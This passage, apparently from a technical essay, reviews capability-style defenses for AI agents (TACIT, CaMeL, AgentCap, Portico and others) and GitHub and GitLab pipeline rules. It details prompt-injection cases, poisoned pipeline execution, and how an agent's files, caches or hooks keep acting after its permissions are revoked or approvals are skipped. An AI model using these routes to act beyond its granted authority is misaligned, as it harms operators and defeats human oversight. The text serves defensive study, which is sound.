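A defender of capability languages can reply that installing a package doesn't require ambient authority. A loader could give each install script capabilities for only its own package's directory, a compiler, and perhaps one address to download a file from. A procedural macro needs even less, since it mainly takes code and returns more code. Midori did part of this. Its compiler could safely run a function during compilation if the function used no outside resources and had no access to a clock, because such a function always gave the same answer for the same input.

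The reply is correct in principle. The main difficulty is the disruption to users, and most of the disruption reported so far comes from the simpler step of blocking scripts. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, a guide for users of a web publishing system, warns that an installation can appear to succeed but leave a package broken. Image processing or the database connection may then fail during a deployment or while the site is running. ApostropheCMS's starter projects come with the approvals already filled in, which avoids these failures, but few of their users will decide for themselves which scripts to allow.

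Real confinement would need a list of capabilities for each script instead of a yes or no. Somebody would have to write these lists, and the experience with taming suggests that some would allow too much. Existing scripts are also written as if they can call any tool on the machine. Using a fresh virtual machine for each installation, the same fix as for a runner on Linux, is cruder but requires no changes to the scripts. This is probably the better first step for most projects.

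Neither method limits what the files produced by the scripts can do later. Many packages need an install script to compile part of their code into machine code for the user's computer. The application then loads the result into its own process. JavaScript's rules do not restrict machine code, and Joe-E bans native methods because Java's rules do not restrict them either. Even a perfectly confined install script could therefore produce a library that later uses all the application's access. Compiling that part of the package to WebAssembly instead would keep it confined when the application runs it, if its developers were willing to adapt it.

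Code generated by a macro or a compile-time function also remains after the build ends. A function with no capabilities could still calculate a directory name that the compiler stores in a deployment tool. When the tool runs with K, that name is as risky as a directory setting in R.

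## Capability systems built for AI agents

Since 2025, several researchers have built systems that put capabilities, or something they call capabilities, between an agent and its tools. These systems control what the agent does while it is working, and they stopped most or all of the attacks in their designers' tests. They offer much less protection once the agent has written a file it was allowed to write, because the program that later runs the file is usually outside the system.

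### Tools that accept any argument

An agent framework is a library that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Each lets a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is acceptable. If an agent has a refund tool, the framework will run it with any amount and account the model supplies, as long as the request is in the right format.

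Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop with LangChain and gave the framework a fixed request to send the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code made the change. When a program called ScopeGate checked the same request first, it refused the request because the account was not on a list the operator had written. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that was given the reasons its earlier requests had failed. An earlier version of ScopeGate had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the spending limit did not catch.

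The audit covers default settings in public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and does not report a vulnerability in any of the products, since developers can add their own checks. The title uses "capability" to mean the choice of tools, but a refund tool that takes any account number is only weakly a capability in the security sense. The developer supplies the access and the model supplies the account number, and a similar split between access and name caused the failure in Hardy's compiler. Under capability discipline, the agent could receive a tool that pays only one account, so the model could not supply a wrong account number.

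ScopeGate's lists must come from a place the model cannot write to, so an operator could not keep them in R. For a file-writing tool, the lists could limit which files the agent changes, but ScopeGate is not involved when another program reads those files.

### Types that record capabilities

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT compiles each program and runs it only if the compiler finds no errors.

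Compilers for many languages give every value a type, such as text or whole number, and reject programs that misuse the value. Scala's compiler can also record in a value's type which capabilities it might use. The type `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns nothing useful and may use the capability `f`, perhaps to write to a file. A function that uses no capabilities has the type `String -> Unit`, and Odersky and colleagues call such a function pure.

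Their method needs a language with three properties:

- Capability safety: a program can neither forge a capability nor hide that it needs one.
- Capability completeness: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, except for effects that the system can contain while the program runs.
- Local purity: the types can limit part of a program to certain capabilities, or to none.

Ordinary Scala is not capability-safe, because features such as reflection can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. TACIT therefore compiles agents' programs in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Safe mode still permits exceptions, since even dividing by zero can cause one. TACIT catches them while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, a form of containment that completeness allows. An agent's program must use TACIT's own library to access files, other programs and the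 network.

### A program that compiles and one that does not

An operator can mark some directories as classified. Text from these directories arrives inside a wrapper, and a program can work on it only through methods such as `map`, which accept only pure functions. The compiler accepts this program, which shortens examples by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val key = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
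  println(key.map(k => k.trim))
}
```

Here `map` removes stray spaces from the key without taking it out of the wrapper. The agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real key on a separate channel. The compiler rejects this version:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val key = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(k => println(k))
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` is not pure, and the program never runs. An agent that needs a summary of a secret document can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary it gets back is also wrapped.

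Access to files is also temporary. `requestFileSystem` gives the program a capability for one directory until the block's closing brace. The program cannot keep the capability after that, because the compiler rejects any result whose type refers to it.

Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the library, the system that runs the compiled code and the optional second model. They assume the main model may be cooperating fully with an attacker, and they distrust every program it writes and everything it reads. This assumption covers an agent with its own aim as well as one misled by hostile text. They want to stop the agent from sending classified data where it should not go, and stop outside text from steering it into actions beyond its capabilities. They do not address wrong answers or leaks through timing.

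### Tests of TACIT

In the main experiment, agents worked on a software project that contained a directory of secrets. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injections. They also tested 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for the secrets, either openly or under a pretext. They ran every trial with and without the wrapper. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

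| Trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper | Either model, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with an injection | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 11 with a malicious request | 81.8% | 27.3% | 100% |

The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, perhaps because without it the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. Writing Scala did not hurt performance much on other tests either. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

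The 100% figures measure only leaks, so a trial would have counted as secure even if the agent had left a harmful script in the project, as long as it revealed no secret. The guarantee also lacks a complete proof. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode needs a further argument to show that it provides capability safety and local purity.

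### A deployment script that compiles

Suppose the project is R and the user has given the agent write access to it. By the same rules, the compiler would accept this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  access("/project/deploy.sh").write(script)
}
```

`script` is ordinary text, and the program uses only the file access that the user intended. That night, the runner executes `deploy.sh` with K and changes P.

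All three properties hold for the agent's program. Its only effect was to write a file, and it had a capability for that. The compiler doesn't analyze the runner, and the type of `write` doesn't mention K. But the change to P matters for safety, and none of the agent's capabilities regulated it, so completeness fails for the agent and the runner together. In Miller's terms, TACIT limits the agent's permissions but not all of its authority.

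Odersky and colleagues claim only that the code an agent submits performs safe operations. They also write that the agent "interacts with the world only through its granted capabilities", which a reader could easily take to cover everything the agent causes.

Odersky and colleagues do acknowledge a version of this problem within a session. TACIT can let an agent run outside commands from an approved list, and those commands are not subject to safe mode. The researchers recommend a sandbox and a list restricted to specific safe commands, with `sbt` as one example. `sbt` is a Scala build tool that runs the build definition it finds in the project. If `sbt` is on the list, an agent that can edit that definition can run code that safe mode never checked, with whatever access `sbt` has, so protection comes mostly from the sandbox.

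Users can extend the library, so they could require a separate capability for writing to deployment scripts. The types would then show which parts of a program might change these scripts. Like the forwarder that refuses changes to scripts, this approach depends on a complete list of the scripts.

### CaMeL's tags

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the word "capability" for something else. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks on an agent's plan before it runs, describes the original design:

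1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
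5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the program replies to an email. Hostile text in the email might make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it cannot change the planner's program or add another step. The policy can then refuse to send a confidential document to an address that came from the email.

CaMeL's designers define capabilities as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships", a definition that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes. That paper models the tags as labels and the policies as tests on labels, which seems a better description. A capability in the usual sense lets its holder use an object, but a tagged email address gives a program no access to anything. The tag only informs the policy's decision, and the interpreter has access to the tools.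 The policies limit what the plan can do. The plan does not run with a short list of references and no other access, as the word "capabilities" in CaMeL's name might suggest. CaMeL is closer to systems that use information-flow labels, such as FIDES.

For written files, CaMeL's tags have one advantage over TACIT's types. A CaMeL policy could block text from a stranger's email from being saved in a build script, whereas TACIT's compiler would accept that text unless the operator had wrapped it. But an ordinary file does not store the tags, so a runner outside CaMeL cannot check them when it opens the script. CaMeL also trusts the planning model, so a harmful script that the model put directly into its plan would have no tag marking an untrusted source.

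*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents. In its opening example, an attacker stores an injection in a database, and the injection then passes from one agent to another. The stored text is an artifact in the sense used here, though the danger comes from agents obeying it rather than a program executing it.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, TACIT and CaMeL were run with the same two models, and each let through one of 1,926 attacks. The attack that got past TACIT did little harm. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparably successful at ordinary tasks, but some of the differences are large. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks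 and CaMeL 1.4%.

### Permission for one call

Agents often hold the same credentials for a whole session. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces them with signed tokens. Each token permits one kind of action on one resource, for a short time and a limited number of calls. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment. The system issues it only if several conditions hold, including that the recipient does not come solely from untrusted text. A gateway then checks the token before the call reaches the tool. An agent can delegate access to another agent in the same session, but never more than it has.

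The tokens are fairly close to capabilities proper, since the holder cannot forge them and each one identifies what it permits. The check on the recipient works more like CaMeL's tags. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the combination on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of injection attacks. Each pair of figures is without and then with AgentCap:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
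|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

These figures come from a single run of each test. The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o either targeted only the text of the agent's reply or used values that the policy had not marked for checking. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao claim that every call that reaches a tool satisfies the configured policy, but they say that AgentCap can't compensate for a policy that trusts the wrong source.

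They leave tracking sources across sessions and in an agent's long-term memory to future work. A token for writing to R would soon expire, but AgentCap has no rule about what may happen to the file afterwards.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) focuses on where each part of a permission comes from. Its system, IntentCap, issues short-lived permissions called leases. Each detail of a lease has exactly one proper source: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's description or the results of earlier steps.

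For example, suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post an issue (a note to a project's developers) in a named repository. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, but the repository's name may come only from the user. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the checker blocks the call. The lease expires once the agent has posted the issue.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing sets of tests through IntentCap, which accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, so keeping the sources apart matters, at least on these events. They have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent that uses IntentCap.

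The issue stays in the repository after the lease expires. By design, it contains text from the PDFs, which a coding agent might later read as a request for work. IntentCap could label that text as untrusted only for agents it controls.

### Permission for one subtask

A coding agent may need a file for only part of its task and still have access to it hours later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, calls the leftover access lingering authority and built a system, Portico, to remove it. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it can ask for later and which events end each grant. The main example goes like this:

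1. The agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to `src/api.py` and that file's tests.
2. It asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so Portico issues handles for reading and writing the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries a handle again, and Portico refuses.

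A grant neither ends nor extends just because the agent says it has finished. The handles are much like true capabilities, because each refers to a particular file and permits a particular use of it. Cancelling the handles works like switching off Redell's caretaker.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all 10 runs of a test in which the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had ended. Portico refused all 10 late attempts, and the other version allowed them all. In a separate test of writes through old handles, Portico allowed none of the 6 writes and the other version allowed all 6.

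These results mainly confirm that the mechanism works, since a system that never withdraws access could hardly have refused. They do not estimate how often a real agent would misuse leftover access, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim they do. The guarantee also assumes that every tool call goes through Portico and that the contract is sensible.

Portico made agents somewhat less successful. In one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. When agents could not be granted more access during the task, their success rate fell to 21%. In separate tests on real repositories, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with Portico and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had ended a grant too early and provided no way to renew it.

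The agent edited `src/serialization.py` before Portico cancelled the handles, and the edit stays in the file. The tests that end the grant also run the edited code, so the agent's code may influence whether they pass and therefore when the agent's access ends. The sandbox determines what that code can reach during the tests, and Santos-Grueiro treats the sandbox as a separate matter.

The same applies to some of the later tests, which included attempts to alter Git's records or hooks. Hooks are small programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Portico blocked changes made through expired handles, but if an agent had changed a hook while its handle was valid, the changed hook would still be there the next time somebody used Git.

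### The file outlasts the permission

Suppose the agent has permission to write to R from time t₀ to t₁, and the runner executes a script from R at a later time t₂. The runner uses whatever R contains at t₂, including anything the agent wrote while it had permission. Withdrawing the permission at t₁ prevents later writes by the agent, but it does not change the script, the runner's permission to read it, or the runner's use of K.

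It can even make the system look safer than it is. Just after t₁, the agent no longer has an arrow to R, so a topology-only bound on authority calculated then includes no path from the agent to P. That bound is correct for anything new the agent might do, but it omits the effects of the script already in R. To include them, an analyst has to start the calculation at t₀ or treat every file the agent wrote as though the agent were still writing it.

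*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, states that revoking a permission does not invalidate actions already completed. Santos-Grueiro notes that cancelling a handle stops only new requests, not calls in progress, unless the system checks the handle again immediately before the effect.

The problem also arises when the artifact is a note in an agent's own memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a filter that hides revoked facts from an agent. The filter worked well until the agent could write to its own memory. An agent that had already acted on such a fact would record its decision as a new, current entry, which the filter did not hide because the entry was not marked as revoked. In later steps, ordinary retrieval returned the unsafe conclusion in 95.8% to 98.0% of runs.

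One possible remedy is for the destination to check again that the permission is still valid. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) compares three ways to stop an action that a worker program has already prepared. When the controller only asked the worker to cancel, the worker acknowledged the request, but the action still took effect. Blocking the worker from gaining new access did not stop the action either. The action failed only when the destination also checked the permission.

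P or the runner could make such a check before deploying a change, but people usually want code to outlive the session in which an agent wrote it. If the runner rejected every file whose author no longer had write permission, it would reject nearly all of the agent's legitimate work along with the harmful script. The runner needs a record of where the file came from and whether anyone has approved it since.

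*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to keeping that information after a session. The system is for agents that store memories, create tools and resume from saved checkpoints. Restoring an old checkpoint does not bring back permissions revoked since it was saved. Data keeps labels that record its sources and how far to trust them, and an operation can require a minimum level of trust. An operation inside Agent libOS could therefore reject text that an agent had saved from an untrusted page long before. An ordinary deployment service would not have access to the labels. Zhang also does not claim that the system can undo irreversible effects outside it.

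An approval can become outdated, because a file can change after someone approves it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 published security advisories in which an action with a lasting effect went beyond what a user or operator had approved. In 12, the product did more than the approval covered from the start. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry.

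One of the agent toolkits in the same paper ties each approval to a fingerprint of the call's arguments. This works if the argument is the text of a command. But if the argument is only the name of a script, the fingerprint doesn't change when the agent rewrites the script, so the approval would also need a fingerprint of the file's contents.

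## How build and deployment services hand out authority

None of these agent systems controls the runner. In most software projects the runner belongs to a build service such as GitHub Actions or GitLab CI/CD. (CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, which means building, testing and releasing software automatically after each change.) Neither service follows capability discipline. A file's authority when it runs depends on who triggered the run, which branch the file is on, and which credentials the project has stored.

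GitHub tightened many of its rules in 2026. GitHub (2026) wrote in its roadmap for the year that attackers were targeting the automation itself as well as the software it builds. The new rules close several routes from an agent's file to K, but most of them are aimed at outsiders rather than at an agent with write access to R.

### One run on GitHub

Suppose the agent pushes a change to a new branch of R (a separate line of versions) and opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge the branch into its main version. A run then goes like this:

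1. An event arrives. It can be a push, a pull request, a comment, a scheduled time or a manual request. By default, anyone with write access to the repository can trigger workflows, according to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*.
2. GitHub finds the workflow files that respond to the event. Each branch may have its own version of a file, and the type of event determines which version runs.
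3. A runner starts. A job on one of GitHub's own machines can last up to six hours. Projects can also provide their own machines, where a job can last five days.
4. The job receives its credentials. GitHub creates a new token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for every job. It works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. The workflow can also ask for secrets that the project has stored, such as K.
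5. The steps execute. Typically, the first step copies the repository's files onto the machine and later steps run commands on them.

The second and fourth steps matter most for P. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how these two steps differ between events. In the table below, a fork is someone else's copy of a repository, and its owner usually can't write to the original.

| Event | Version of the workflow file that runs | Usual access |
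|---|---|---|
| Push | The one in the pushed commit | The project's normal token and secrets |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the same repository | The one in the proposed merge | The project's normal token and secrets |
| `pull_request` from a fork | The one in the proposed merge | A read-only token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The one on the default branch | A token that can write, and secrets |

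The default branch is the project's main version. `pull_request_target` exists for jobs such as labelling a stranger's pull request, which need write access but don't need to run the stranger's code.

The agent can write to R, so its pull request comes from a branch of the same repository. Unless another rule prevents it, GitHub runs the agent's version of the workflow file with the project's normal access.

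A workflow file can set its own token's permissions and name the secrets it uses, so the premise that whoever loads an artifact chooses its endowment fails here. As of March 2026, GitHub attached secrets to a whole repository or organisation, so a new workflow file could name a secret that an administrator had stored for an old one.

On GitHub, an action is a packaged step that many projects reuse. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* warns that an action can read the job's token even if the workflow never passes it on. The token is therefore ambient authority for every action in the job. The token's permissions depend on a project setting. According to GitHub, the token can by default read and write issues and packages under the permissive setting, while under the restricted setting it can read packages but has no access to issues.

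### GitLab and the person who pressed the button

GitLab also creates a token for each job and cancels it when the job finishes. According to GitLab's *CI/CD job token*, however, this token has the same access level as the user who triggered the pipeline, although it can reach fewer resources than that user's personal token.

If the agent has its own GitLab account with access only to R, any pipeline it triggers gets a token with no more than the agent's access. This is close to the policy of giving loaded code no more authority than its author held. But the person who triggers a pipeline may not have written the code in it. If a maintainer pushes the next commit or starts a job by hand, the agent's script runs with a token that has the maintainer's level of access. The rule also limits only the job token. If the project has stored K as a variable for its pipelines, K grants the same access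 no matter who started the job.

GitLab also limits access between projects. By default, a project accepts job tokens only from its own pipelines, and an administrator has to add other projects to an allowlist. The user who triggers the job must also be a member of the project and have permission for the action. GitLab's design document *Low-Privilege CI Job Tokens* proposes computing the token's permissions as the intersection of the allowlist, a list of permitted resources, and the user's role. The proposal leaves out the role of the person who wrote the code. Adding it to the intersection would deal with the maintainer's push.

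### Five kinds of artifact

A workflow file is only one of the things an agent can leave for a more powerful program.

| Artifact | Who can write it | What runs or obeys it | Authority it then has | Who chose that authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | Anyone who can push to a branch or propose a change | The build service | The job's token and any secrets the file can request | Administrators, and partly the file's author |
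| Script called by a workflow | The same people | A step in the job | Everything that step can access | The workflow file's author |
| Webhook message | The sending service, using text from whoever caused the event | The program at the receiving address | That program's credentials | That program's owner |
| Shared build cache | Any run whose cache token allows writing | A later run that restores the cache | The later job's token and secrets | The later workflow's author |
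| Configuration for an editor or agent | Anyone who can write to the project's files | The editor or agent that opens the project | The developer's account, or the agent's tools | The developer, or whoever set up the agent |

In every row except the first, the person who chose the authority may not know the artifact exists. Whoever writes a deployment workflow gives a step access to K because the step needs it, but cannot know what the script will contain next month.

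The risk in the webhook row depends heavily on the receiver. A receiver can check that a message came from GitHub, but the agent may still have chosen the branch name or commit title inside it. If the receiver starts one fixed deployment whenever a message arrives, the agent controls only the timing. If it uses the branch name to decide what to deploy, the name is as risky as a directory setting in R. A program outside GitHub can also start a workflow by sending GitHub a `repository_dispatch` event.

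A build cache saves files from one run, such as downloaded packages, so that later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. The saved files are often programs, so a run that restores a cache may load code that another run wrote. In a discussion of possible changes, GitHub explained that every workflow run automatically received a credential for the cache, regardless of the permissions set in the workflow file. Even if an author removed every listed permission from a job, the job could still write files to the cache that a release job would restore.

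The last row has begun to overlap with the first. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions, maintainers describe a task in plain English in a Markdown file, and the tool compiles that file into an ordinary workflow. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) lists sorting issues, writing tests and updating documentation as typical tasks. Someone who edits one of these Markdown files may therefore be changing a pipeline, even though the file looks like a page of notes.

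### Poisoned pipeline execution

The security organisation OWASP calls the build-service part of this problem poisoned pipeline execution. It is fourth in the list that Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023) presents, which draws on a study of hundreds of build systems, discussions with experts and published incidents. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* explains that an attacker who can change files in the source repository, but has no access to the build environment, uses those changes to make the pipeline run malicious commands.

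In direct poisoned pipeline execution, the attacker changes the pipeline's own configuration, such as a workflow file. In the indirect form, the attacker instead changes a script or tool that the configuration refers to. Sheldon's *Protecting against poisoned pipeline execution* also describes a public form, in which a stranger proposes a change to a public repository. This is especially risky if the same build service also handles private repositories.

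With the agent in the attacker's place, this is the example of R, the runner and P. The distinction between the direct and indirect forms helps in judging the platforms' rules, several of which protect workflow files but not scripts. But OWASP's category is narrower than indirect action, since it doesn't cover an editor that executes a file on a developer's laptop or a second agent that obeys a note.

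### Editing a workflow and starting one

A GitHub access token needs a separate permission to add or change workflow files, even if it can write to the rest of the repository. An agent that works only through a token without this permission can't edit a workflow directly. It can still affect what the workflow does indirectly, by editing the build scripts, test files and package lists the workflow uses, because the rule treats these as ordinary files.

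Workflow execution protections, introduced in June 2026, restrict the build service instead. Until then, according to GitHub (2026), a workflow ran from the file in the commit that triggered it, so someone with access to the repository could change the file to run malicious code. Administrators can now list which people and programs may trigger workflows and which events may start them. An agent could have write access to R but be unable to start a run. Smith (2026) reported on the feature in September in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, and GitHub has since made it generally available.

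These protections are optional, except for a default that concerns `pull_request_target`. They also check who triggered a run, not who wrote the files in it. If the agent's script reaches the main branch and a permitted developer pushes an unrelated correction the next day, that push starts a run that executes the agent's script. A nightly scheduled run has the same effect. For the agent in the example, the rule delays an indirect action until someone else or a schedule triggers a run, which may take only minutes on a busy project.

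Another rule fixes which versions of reusable actions a workflow loads. An action's owner can normally move a version name to different code after a project has reviewed the action. Since October 2026, a project can keep a lockfile that records the exact version of each action, including the actions that other actions use. Administrators can require a lockfile, according to GitHub (2026). The lockfile restricts what the runner loads from other repositories, but it does not restrict a script inside R. GitHub (2026) also notes that locking a dependency does not show that it is safe.

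### Runs that a job starts

A workflow can change the repository it runs in, which could trigger another workflow that makes another change. To prevent accidental loops, GitHub doesn't start workflows for most events that a job causes with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`. For example, if a job pushes code with this token, workflows that normally run on a push don't start.

There are two exceptions:

- A job can use its token to send `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, which always start runs.
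- When a job opens or updates a pull request, GitHub creates the resulting runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

Until GitHub added the second exception in June 2026, these pull requests could not run workflows at all. *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (GitHub, 2026) explains that people sometimes merged them by accident without any tests. The strict rule kept generated code away from credentials before a merge, but it also removed one of the checks that might have found a fault in that code.

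The rule restricts the build service so that a low-privilege job can't change a file and immediately trigger a more privileged job that runs it. The changed file remains, however, and the more privileged job will run it the next time someone pushes to that branch.

This protection also applies only to the job's own token. In *Document GITHUB_TOKEN pull request workflow approval behavior*, salmanmkc and Clark advise developers who want such runs to start without approval to use a GitHub App's token or a personal access token instead. That advice is reasonable for trusted automation, but giving an agent a personal token so that its tests run promptly also removes the protection. According to GitLab's *CI/CD job token*, a job's token can call the service that triggers pipelines, subject to other access rules.

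A related GitHub setting stops workflows from approving pull requests. Without it, a job might give the approval that a protected branch requires from a second person. GitHub (2022) extended the setting so that administrators could also stop workflows from creating pull requests.

### Contributions from outside

GitHub's oldest limits apply to outside contributors. Since 2021, it has required someone with write access to approve workflow runs for first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). Pull requests from forks get a read-only token and no secrets. GitHub treats pull requests from Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, the same way, even though Dependabot works inside the repository. Restricting the token and secrets reduces the authority the runner starts with, so neither workflow files nor scripts have secrets or write access to use.

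`pull_request_target` can undo the protection. By default it runs only code from the main branch, but some workflow authors want to test a stranger's change with access to secrets, so they make the job fetch and run the stranger's files. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and lists build scripts, test commands, dependencies and configuration files among the things that could then run with the project's secrets.

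GitHub responded in 2026 with three changes:

- In June, the standard action for copying a repository's files onto a runner began to refuse the most common forms of this mistake. GitHub (2026) notes that a workflow can still fetch the files with other commands, start from another event such as a comment, or switch the check off.
- Also in June, runs that a stranger can trigger lost the ability to write to the main branch's cache, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes. They can still read it.
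- GitHub set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. A project that needs the event can explicitly allow it, and private repositories are exempt, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026).

The agent in the example mostly falls outside these rules because it pushes directly to R and has no fork. Once its build script is on the main branch, a push there starts a run with a token that can write to the cache, because GitHub counts a push as a trusted event. The script could then save an altered tool in the cache, and a later release job could restore it. A newer setting, `cache-mode`, lets a workflow's author give each job write, read or no access to the cache. Giving the build job read access and the release job none would close this route but make builds slower.

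An owner could instead make the agent work from a fork, as an outside contributor would. Builds of its pull requests would then run without K by default, and the agent would need no write access to R. This takes little effort and seems underrated, though it protects P only until someone merges the agent's change.

### Keys tied to a branch or environment

A project can store K in an environment, GitHub's name for a deployment target with its own secrets and rules. The rules can allow only certain branches to use the environment. If the agent's branch isn't one of them, a workflow file on that branch can still refer to K, but GitHub won't supply it.

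GitHub used to compare an environment's branch protection rule with a pull request's source branch. Since a change announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), it compares the rule with the version that the run executes. For an ordinary pull request, that version is the proposed merge, so a rule that admits only the main branch excludes it.

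A project can also avoid storing a permanent key. According to GitHub, a workflow can use a standard called OpenID Connect to get tokens directly from a cloud provider. These tokens are short-lived, so a stolen one soon stops working. The provider can require the request to come from a particular repository, branch or environment.

Both measures restrict the runner, and together they block the direct and indirect routes from an unmerged branch to K. They do not restrict what merged code does. A script can replace everything on P in a few seconds, so a short token lifetime protects against theft much better than against misuse. In March 2026 GitHub's machines also allowed unrestricted outgoing network connections, so a script could send a token elsewhere while the token was still valid. GitHub planned a firewall outside the virtual machine, where even a script with full control of the machine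 could not change it.

The same roadmap proposed scoped secrets, which a project could tie to a particular workflow file as well as to a branch. GitHub wrote that "modified or unexpected workflows won't receive credentials". Whoever manages a secret, rather than the workflow's author, would then decide which workflows receive it. GitHub also planned to stop giving everyone with write access the right to manage secrets. As the roadmap describes them, though, scoped secrets are tied to the workflow and its context, so an unmodified workflow that calls a modified script would still receive them.

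### Approval before an agent's changes run

Some of GitHub's rules for Copilot, its own coding agent, restrict the agent. Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and GitHub never passes it comments from people without write access (GitHub, *About coding agent*). Since August 2025, it has acted on a comment on its pull request only when someone with write access mentions it by name (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025).

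The most important rule here restricts the runner. When Copilot pushes a change, workflows don't run until a person approves them. Requiring approval can stop either form of poisoned pipeline before the first run, if the reviewer notices the problem. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* advises reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to workflow files. Changes to test scripts deserve the same care, but reviewers may well give them less because they look like ordinary work.

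Approval is also slow. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn it off so that Copilot could get its test results sooner. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that this carries risks, since workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub still requires approval by default. With approval off, the only protection is the limit on what the workflows can access, so the setting is much safer for a project that keeps K in an environment restricted to the main branch than for one that stores K for the whole repository.

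If a project requires approvals before a merge, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, according to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*. This stops one developer from using Copilot to get around a rule that two people must be involved in a change.

These rules apply only when GitHub identifies a change as made by an agent. If another company's agent pushes with a developer's own credentials, GitHub records the developer as the author and applies the developer's rules. An owner who wants the stricter rules to apply has to give the agent a separate identity.

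Another check doesn't depend on identity. Since July 2026, GitHub has held some workflow runs in public repositories for approval because it identifies them as potentially malicious. The approval must come through a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026), so an agent with only an access token can't release its own run, though a browser agent working in the developer's session perhaps could. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub has not disclosed how it selects these runs or its expected error rate. The check may catch attacks, but without this information nobody can use it to calculate a bound on P.

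### A merge that follows every rule

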